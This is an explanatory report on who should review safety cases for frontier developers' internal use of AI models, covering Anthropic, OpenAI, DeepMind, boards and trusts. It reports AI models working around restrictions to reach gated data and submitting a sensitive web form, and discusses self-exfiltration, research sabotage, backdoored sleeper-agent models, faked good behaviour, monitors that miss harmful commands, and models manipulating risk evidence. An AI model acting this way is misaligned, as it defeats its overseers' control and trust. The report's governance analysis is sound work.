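# Who should review safety cases for the internal use of high-capability AI models

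## What a safety case for internal use is, and what its reviewer has to judge

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use those models in-house before anyone outside can use them. Their staff use them to write software, run experiments and help train the next model. Internal use means use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. A safety case for internal use is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that such use is acceptably safe. The company writes the safety case, and a reviewer then has to decide whether the argument holds. The company's own safety staff and executives, its board or trustees, independent experts, or government bodies could review it.

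### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases are much older than the AI industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Until then, regulators had mostly given engineers design rules to follow. After several accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases spread as the alternative.

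Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the idea to advanced AI models. They start by assuming that a system is unsafe until its developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. These reasons have four parts: a claim (which they call an objective), the arguments for it, the evidence supporting those arguments, and the scope in which all of these hold.

Suppose, for example, that a company wants to let a model run research code overnight with nobody watching. The claim is that this will not lead to serious harm, meaning that the model will not copy itself to outside machines or tamper with the training of its successor. The argument is that the model cannot reach the outside network or the files that hold its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that a separate monitoring program reads every command and alerts an engineer who can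 halt the run. The evidence is the company's network settings and a trial in which the monitor flagged 188 of 200 harmful commands. The scope is this version of the model, on this computing cluster, in runs of up to eight hours, for three months. If the company retrains the model or gives it internet access, the case no longer applies and someone has to write a new one.

Twelve of the 200 commands got through, and it is not obvious who should say whether that matters.

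### Why internal use needs a case of its own

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has argued that powerful AI can cause harm before it is released. Thieves can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, or the model itself, working as an agent inside the company, might sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere. AI safety testing has mostly been aimed at the day of release, much as crash tests and drug trials come before a sale. That timing makes sense when customers bear most of the danger, but testing a model after months of internal use can't prevent harm during those months.

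A company may use a model internally for weeks or months before announcing or launching it, and may never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before launch, according to a 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model in heavy use inside Anthropic for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

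Models in this position may also operate under looser rules. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, that safeguards often reduce capability, and that a company has less incentive to accept that loss when customers won't see the model. They also expect internal models to have wider permissions. A model that automates research needs computing power and access to the company's code, and it could end up able to alter the tools that oversee it. They acknowledge that much of this was inference, because in 2025 they found no public evidence of what internal models could access.

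Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic has described using "helpful-only" versions of Mythos Preview, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing. They therefore define internal use to include both unreleased models and released ones that staff run with fewer filters or broader access. Stix and colleagues use a narrower definition, which covers only systems available exclusively to the developer. The broader definition seems better for a reviewer, because an engineer with an unfiltered copy of a public model can do things that no customer can.

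Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists incidents in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal, and nothing in the account suggests otherwise. But a safety case written about customer use would not have covered a model that misbehaves during the developer's own tests.

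Delaney and colleagues propose that a safety case for internal use cover means, motive and opportunity. This involves asking whether the model could covertly do serious harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether the controls in place would let it. The developer should ask the same questions separately about any employee who might abuse the model. The hypothetical case above relies entirely on lack of opportunity. Such arguments need regular testing because controls fail in ways nobody foresaw. Arguments from lack of means weaken as models improve. Delaney and colleagues expect safety cases to rely mostly on motive in the long run, which is a problem because motive is hard to measure and models sometimes fake good behaviour.

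The scope of a safety case is also hard to define for internal use. A public release happens on a specific date, but internal models keep changing through short-lived variants and new tools, and a series of small changes can produce a system notably riskier than the one assessed. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a new case whenever means, motive or opportunity has grown, with a quarterly report as a backstop.

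This became more pressing in November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released to the public, and that some people were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. Outsiders cannot check what anonymous staff say about models that nobody else has seen. But if a company keeps a model in-house because it is too dangerous to sell, every check that depends on release no longer applies to the model that worries its staff most. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which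 does not address internal use.

### From the affirmative case to the Risk Report

Anthropic has published the fullest record of how companies came to write such arguments. Its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, adopted in May 2025, included a threshold for automated research, the level of capability at which models could replace the company's researchers or sharply speed up AI progress. The threshold had two steps, and a model would reach the lower one once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. For a model past that step, the company promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developer did not intend) and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. This requirement depended on the model's capability and applied whether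 or not the model was for sale.

Anthropic (2025) set out the kind of argument it expected to need later in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, and published the report with reviews from an internal team and from METR. Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, so the duty did not yet apply and no decision under the policy depended on the result.

The following February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold, but wrote that this was increasingly difficult to establish and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, on 24 February, it rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, periodic documents in which it makes its case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Mythos Preview became available to staff the same day. Anthropic's public argument about that model, the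 *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), came out with the announcement in April.

The first of the new documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, already arranged its discussion of sabotage under numbered claims. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on models including the unreleased Model 2, has eight such claims in its section on misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A later one is that the company's list of threats is sufficient, and another is that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

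Other developers have acknowledged the problem in their policies. Delaney and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's framework, which describes safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments, and OpenAI's, which calls for safeguards that withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models. Such policies commit a company to managing a risk, but a reviewer needs an argument that the risk from a particular model is acceptable, which the policies do not provide. Legislators in California and New York have also written reporting on internal use into law.

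### What the reviewer has to judge

The reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is complete. In the invented case, the company documents its network and its monitor but offers nothing about the experiment results that the model writes, which might later feed into the training of other models. A reviewer can find a gap like that only by knowing what evidence the safety case should include. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to explain any evidence they leave out, because a reader otherwise cannot tell a considered omission from an oversight. They also want developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions.

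A reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is true, for example whether the monitor did flag 188 commands, or whether someone ran the trial on an older version of the model. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers verify selected items, for instance by rerunning a few tests, which requires access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the company's report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the facts as described, but they have to take the company's word for those facts.

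The reviewer also has to judge the reasoning, and may accept all the facts in a safety case but reject the conclusion drawn from them. The February Risk Report is an example. Anthropic's models had by then reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests for autonomous work, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observed that Anthropic's judgment of capability, and so of risk, rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. Such a survey can be complete and honestly reported but still be weak support for a claim about what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues find a cruder version of this fault in a published template for AI safety cases, which gives evidence for a claim of no risk from a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the two.

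Finally, the reviewer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which expertise alone cannot settle. An engineer can estimate how often the monitor will miss a harmful command and what might follow, but cannot determine by measurement whether the company should be allowed to take that risk.

More testing can't settle which standard of acceptable risk to use, and there are at least two defensible options. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a fixed ceiling, under which the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more must be below one in ten million. Delaney and colleagues prefer a comparative standard, under which internal use should add no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. Unlike a fixed ceiling, the comparative standard lets a company take more risk internally as public models become more dangerous.

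Most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe do not work at the company. METR makes a related point about misuse by staff: society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. So whoever accepts the remaining risk needs not only knowledge but also recognised authority to accept it on others' behalf, and must answer to someone afterwards. In nuclear power and on the railways, a regulator has that authority and must approve the safety case before it grants a licence. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive approve the Risk Reports. One reviewer need not make all four judgments. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, review and decision are separate stages, though the same body sometimes handles both.

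### Substance and procedure

Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case concerns outcomes. Evidence that a developer followed its own policy counts only if the developer can also show why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. A procedural audit is easily mistaken for a review, but it only checks whether the team ran the required tests on time and whether the right people signed. Those checks are useful, and people can do them without knowing much about AI.

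Reviewing its own compliance in 2024, Anthropic found a lapse of each kind. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The delay broke a rule but probably didn't affect anyone's safety, whereas weak prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model's ability, but recognizing that possibility took someone who understood the tests.

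Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for putting procedure ahead of substance, so that the safety case merely confirms what everyone had already decided. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers are heading that way because they tend to write the case once the system exists, whereas engineers in other industries develop it from the first design decisions until the system is retired. The safety case format offers no protection by itself. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. They conclude from older industries that safety cases depend heavily on a capable reviewer, since errors and confirmation bias otherwise go unnoticed.

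### Four questions to ask of any reviewer

To judge the reasoning in a safety case, a reviewer has to understand how models behave and how tests can give misleading results. Developers hold much of that knowledge.

Reviewers might get the published report with passages removed, the full internal version, or access to the logs, the staff and the model itself. Their level of access determines how far they can test whether the safety case is complete and true.

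A reviewer's independence depends partly on what they stand to lose. An employee has a salary and colleagues to think of, and an outside firm may want the next contract. Buhl and colleagues note that more independent reviewers tend to know less. An ethics board, for example, is more independent than an internal safety team, but it has less time and less hands-on experience of the models.

Some reviewers can only advise, while others can publish their doubts, delay a decision or forbid the use outright. Even a ban has limits, as METR points out, because a trained model's weights can be stolen even if nobody at the company is using it.

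## Review by the company's own safety staff and executives

Anthropic's Risk Reports are approved by the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. Both depend on colleagues who write each report and criticise it before approval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely first on their own staff to examine the evidence and their own managers to act on it.

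### From draft to signature

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's subject specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Anthropic then asks other staff to comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the drafters may revise the report in response. The company usually also asks outside experts it trusts for comments.

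The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. The directors and trustees are normally just informed of the decision, and their approval is needed only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

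The policy sets few requirements for the criticism stage. It does not assign the job to a particular team, and the two officers do not have to answer objections or publish them. But the comments accompany the report, so if an executive ignores a serious objection, the directors can still read it. This constrains executives somewhat, though less than a duty to reply would.

The standard the officers apply has also become looser. Anthropic created the RSO's post in the first version of the policy, in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version specified protections for each capability level, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. An officer applying such a rule mainly had to check whether the protections existed and worked.

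Since the February 2026 rewrite, a Risk Report has had to explain whether the benefits of the models justify their risks. Anthropic says it made the change because fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and because it feared that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Both reasons are reasonable, but the same two people now judge how large the risk is and whether it is worth taking.

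### One officer, several jobs

The RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where the wording is unclear, oversees how the company carries it out, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports from staff who think someone has broken it.

Suppose a research team wants to let a new internal model run experiments unattended for days. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", and the team isn't sure whether its plan counts. The RSO decides what the phrase means and also approves the deployment. If an engineer later complains that this interpretation was too lenient, the complaint may also go to the RSO.

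Holding all these powers can leave the RSO reviewing the results of their own earlier rulings, though a company might understandably give them to the person who knows the policy best. Anthropic has added some limits. The chief executive must also approve each Risk Report, the board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the RSO. None of these limits gives anyone outside management a vote on an ordinary internal deployment.

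Who holds the post matters too. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A founder can refuse a commercial team's request more easily than a mid-level safety manager. But Kaplan has a large personal stake in the company and in the research whose risks he judges.

### The team whose job is to find fault

Anthropic also employs a team to criticise its safety work, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Its leader described the team's role in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, given when version 2 of the policy was new. The staff who test models and build safeguards are the first line of defence, and the Stress-Testing team is the second. It reads their reports, looks for flaws and gives its opinion before the chief executive and the RSO decide.

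The team also does research, much of it on models that it has trained to misbehave. In one project it built models that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Further training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour. The team's leader sees such models as test cases for safety arguments, because an argument that a model is safe is flawed if it would work equally well for a model built to be dangerous. People who have watched a model remain deceptive after safety training are well placed to doubt a reassuring test result, and few organisations employ many such people.

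The team's best-documented review is of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and names Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers. The team could read everything Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company asked it to comment on whether those cuts were appropriate. METR reviewed the report in parallel and received an unredacted draft of the internal review.

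In a talk a month later, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author, Bowman (2025), said that the team had checked the facts and done its own analysis of many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low. The announcement by Bowman and colleagues adds that both sets of reviewers also doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Drafting the report and working with the reviewers led Anthropic to revise its list of threats substantially, and contributed to changes in training meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what the model is doing. The drafters did not accept every criticism, and they published with some disagreements unresolved rather than wait for consensus.

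So the critics had some influence, and the pilot shows that colleagues will criticise an argument whose conclusion they accept. But it gives little evidence about what happens when they reject the conclusion and the executives want to proceed. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, the main draft went to the reviewers in August, and nobody was waiting for the team's approval before using the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the edits that followed clarified the description of the existing situation and did not add safeguards.

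The team has stayed involved since then. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave METR a draft of the team's review of the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave the team the passages it had removed from its public report on the risks of Mythos Preview. Some of the team's work remains private. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR a separate Stress-Testing report on whether Opus 4 had reached the policy's autonomy threshold, but left it out of what it published.

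### A day's review before wide internal use

Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and staff may start using a new model at any point in between. Anthropic promises to explain in the next report how it decided to allow that use and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is useful for learning from mistakes, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

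With Mythos Preview, Anthropic added an earlier check. The system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, describes a 24-hour alignment review before the company opened the model to wide internal use. In a day, reviewers can run existing tests and read the most worrying transcripts, and they might well catch a model that misbehaves openly. A day is too short for much of the work Bowman describes in the pilot, where his colleagues spent most of several months asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond.

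A one-day review therefore has to rely mostly on arguments from earlier work. That may be fine if the new model resembles the last one and runs under the same controls. A much more capable model is harder to review, because the old argument may no longer hold and there is no time to write a new one. By August, the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report had a separate section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

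The same chapter includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. A model can read a long document quickly and may find contradictions that tired colleagues miss. But the chapter aims to show that Anthropic's models, Claude among them, are not hiding dangerous goals. If that claim were false, Claude's favourable opinion would be worth very little. Anthropic similarly advises the industry that once models do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence.

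### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly than Anthropic does. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The framework also applies to significant agents deployed only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do.

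The group is probably better able than a single officer to catch a mistake, because its members know different parts of the business. But it has no veto, so executives who disagree can go ahead, and its influence then depends on whether the board's committee takes an interest.

Google DeepMind divides safety review among councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned the review of a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google as examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first in 2025, while the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King, chaired the second. The framework joined the three councils with "and/or", so a reader could not tell which of them had to agree before a model went into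 use.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for automating AI research. It had previously promised such reviews before external launches. Among the big developers' policies, this is the closest on paper to a safety case for internal use, although it applies only at a high level of capability.

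Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 described a central review led by senior decision-makers. If a model reached the framework's "high" risk level, Meta would not release it and would limit internal access to a core research team. xAI's risk management framework of the same year relied on "risk owners", staff responsible for reducing a particular kind of risk. Assigning each risk to a named person is sensible, but if that person also judges whether the risk has become low enough, the judgment has not been independently reviewed.

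The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies for its summer AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest. Meta had improved and xAI had got worse. The grades cover safety and security in general, so they are at best a rough guide to how these companies review their internal models.

### What insiders know

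The work behind the pilot report is a good argument for inside review. Bowman says it took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people. The authors had expected to make three largely separate arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None of the three held up well enough. Without monitoring, current models could do "quite scary things". The authors could not rule out rare cases in which something pushed a model out of its normal character. Bowman also thought no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to argue convincingly that it would catch attempted sabotage.

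They ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims and using them to assess nine routes to catastrophe one at a time. In the process they found a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of those routes. An outsider would have had trouble finding it, or even knowing whom to ask. Bowman also says METR's review was tricky to set up because the two organisations had to work out what METR should ask for and how to share it.

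Insiders can also act on what they find. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, OpenAI quarantined an internal research model after an incident in 2026 and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. In that case a company stopped its own use of a model, which is the decision at issue here, but it did so after something had gone wrong. The letter also asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs from its test environments. That is a fair question for any developer that cites its access to such records as a reason to trust its own review.

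Employees can start a review quickly because they need no contract or clearance first, and a 24-hour review by outsiders would be hard to arrange from scratch. But speed is only a limited reason to prefer internal reviewers, because the one full safety argument whose history is public took half a year, and most of that time went on gathering facts inside the company.

### What insiders stand to lose

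The obvious worry is that executives have a financial interest in the outcome. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company released two new models on 9 November 2026 and the next day began a round of meetings to pitch its shares to investors before its stock market flotation. A chief executive in that position has strong reasons to want good news about the next model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" (Amodei, 2026). He writes that his strategy of leading by example works best for the company in front, although being in front also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

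Some recent evidence supports his view. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November, less than three weeks after the roadshow began, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Holding back products during a share sale is costly, but the reported pause concerns general release. Internal use gives a developer a different benefit, faster research, which an executive can keep while temporarily giving up sales.

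Junior reviewers face more ordinary pressure. A member of the Stress-Testing team who objects to an internal deployment may be asking colleagues to work for weeks with a weaker model, and people with power over the reviewer's career make the final decision. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is in this field, this pressure is more likely to affect which doubts seem worth raising than to make the reviewer lie.

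Insiders also judge work that they or their friends have done. For example, the February Risk Report drew on a survey of 16 staff, as METR noted. The respondents knew the models well, but they were in effect being asked whether the tools they used every day had become dangerous.

Full access does not guarantee that a company's staff will check the right things. One of Anthropic's best-known safeguards is its set of classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026, eleven months later. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.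 Anthropic published its February Risk Report during this period and, to its credit, disclosed the gap in August.

Internal review seems badly suited to handling misuse by the people in charge. For models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around the company's rules on use. But under Anthropic's own procedure, the chief executive is one of the two people who judge whether such controls are good enough. Anthropic suggests in the same policy that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

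### An internal audit team

One proposed remedy is to keep the reviewers inside the company but have them report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) suggests borrowing this arrangement from banks and listed companies, where it is standard. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. A chief audit executive proposes what to examine and the board approves the plan, so the managers under review do not decide what the auditors examine.

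Such a team could examine the models themselves, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but Gomez and colleagues expect these audits to need scarce specialists and to go out of date quickly. They may not be feasible for unreleased models that change every few days. Auditing decisions takes few resources, and the results stay current longer, but it mostly confirms that the right people met and signed off.

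For internal use, the most promising work for auditors is checking the systems around the model: access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to alarms. An auditor could list every route by which people reach a model and check that the promised filters run on each one. A check like this might have found the gap in the biological weapons filters, and it takes ordinary IT audit skills more than deep knowledge of AI. In the invented example of the overnight research runs, an auditor could confirm the monitor's score but would leave someone else to decide whether the twelve misses are acceptable.

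The auditors would still be employees or contractors paid by the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with a permanent head of audit inside the company and outside specialists who receive different levels of access. They cite Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must similarly make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage severe risks, but they can choose who does the checking.

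Anthropic's policy does not provide for an audit team of this kind. The company promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, and a third-party review about once a year that covers procedure but not substantive results.

### Two hundred readers

Anthropic also relies on its wider staff. Until July 2026, it promised to show the full Risk Report to all employees with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. The company says it made the change because it is growing and some facts important to the risk assessment are too sensitive to share so widely.

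It would still be hard to mislead two hundred internal readers. Hundreds of staff supplied facts for the pilot, and an engineer will probably notice a false description of a system they maintain. Anthropic also expects these readers to speak up if the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the conclusion. If the public version is found to leave out that much, external review becomes compulsory for a model past the automated-research threshold.

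But the promise covers the final report, which the chief executive and the RSO have already approved. The policy also sets no rule for choosing the 200. If most of them are senior staff or people who worked on the report, the company will have shown it to those least likely to be surprised by it. Setting aside places for people from unrelated teams and giving them the draft before the officers sign would take little effort and make the arrangement much more useful.

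### Reporting a breach

An employee who believes that Anthropic has broken its policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly. The recipients of a complaint about the RSO's conduct must include a board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the power of approval with the RSO.

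These are decent protections for someone who finds a broken rule. For example, if an engineer discovers that a monitor described in the Risk Report has been switched off, they have something definite to report, because Anthropic has promised either to keep its practice consistent with the report or to track and disclose the difference.

The engineer's colleague may have a harder problem, because she thinks the monitor runs as described but misses too much for the company to use this model at all. No one has broken the policy, since it leaves that judgment to the chief executive and the RSO, and they have made it. She can comment on the next draft if someone asks her to. She can also raise her concern publicly, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to prevent that, but she would have to argue her case without revealing the confidential evidence for it.

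## Review by boards and trustees

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. It can also overrule management on a single decision, accept a risk in the company's name, and hire advisers who answer to the directors. A safety officer who thinks an internal model is too dangerous has to persuade the chief executive to stop using it, while the board can order the company to stop.

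A board's powers can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week of his dismissal. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. Ending the internal use of one model is a much smaller demand, though the researchers who rely on it might still resist.

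### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board shares oversight with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which the company set up in 2023. Anthropic describes the trust as five people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

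The trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market flotation, the trust holds a special class of shares that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The filing also states that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

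The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described a board of seven seats, four of which the trust fills. In early October one of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive normally breaks a tie, and so could have decided the matter if the trust's directors had voted to halt internal use of a model and the other three had disagreed. The trust may also have less power than a majority of seats suggests. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

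The board and the trust normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. Directors who object to it would therefore have to reverse a decision management has already made, perhaps about a model that staff already use. Anthropic's safety policy does not remove their legal authority to do so.

The board and the trust must both approve going ahead when the case for it relies heavily on comparison with competitors. Suppose Anthropic concluded that letting a model run research code overnight carried a serious risk of sabotage, but that rivals were doing the same with weaker monitoring, so stopping would do little for the world's safety. Anthropic could proceed on that argument only with explicit approval from both bodies. If it also judged the industry-wide risk to be high, the report would have to compare its models and protections with its competitors',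 explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to warn the public and push for regulation.

Requiring a vote here is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that their rivals are worse, and engineers have no special authority to say whether that justifies endangering everyone else. But the requirement depends on how management argues its case. If the chief executive and the RSO conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, as Anthropic did for misalignment in August, they can go ahead without anyone else's approval. The rule therefore does not cover mistaken findings of low risk, which are arguably the errors that most need a second body to catch them.

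The trust gained a more practical power on 29 April 2026, when Anthropic changed its policy to let the trust request an external review of a Risk Report. The review can cover the whole report or particular sections, and its results can be public or private. Under the new policy, the trust must approve the choice of reviewers, but Anthropic only has to consult the board about them. The change also gives the trust regular briefings on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analysis, so the trustees should already know something about a model before its report reaches them.

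The trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report. The Next Web reported this, as did Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz wrote that in the trust's position he would request one next time. The trustees may have thought a request unnecessary because METR was reviewing the misalignment section anyway. Still, the report covered Model 2, which Anthropic intends only for internal use, and the trust could have requested a review of the other sections.

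The board and the trust can also each require external review of a report on a model past the automated-research threshold, by deciding that the public version is too heavily redacted. But this rule applies only once Anthropic has concluded that the model is past the threshold, and the policy does not give the trust a vote on that. A trust that disagreed could request a review anyway. If management ignored the results, the trust's remaining option would be to replace directors, a drastic step for a disagreement about one model.

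### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gives a board committee more direct authority. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Fortune (2025), the committee had four members in November 2025, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee in 2024. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, joined in September 2026.

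In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose the change, but they first obtained commitments that gave OpenAI's safety and security committee some of its powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, and it can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all of that company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

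The agreement also requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, on safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's rule seems better for reviewing a safety case, because a director cannot openly argue that a delay would cost too much. A director could still be thinking about the cost, though, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

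Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured matching powers for the committee, according to a statement reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. She told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to, and her office planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter. OpenAI must also notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. These terms give the committee some protection if OpenAI later wants to weaken it.

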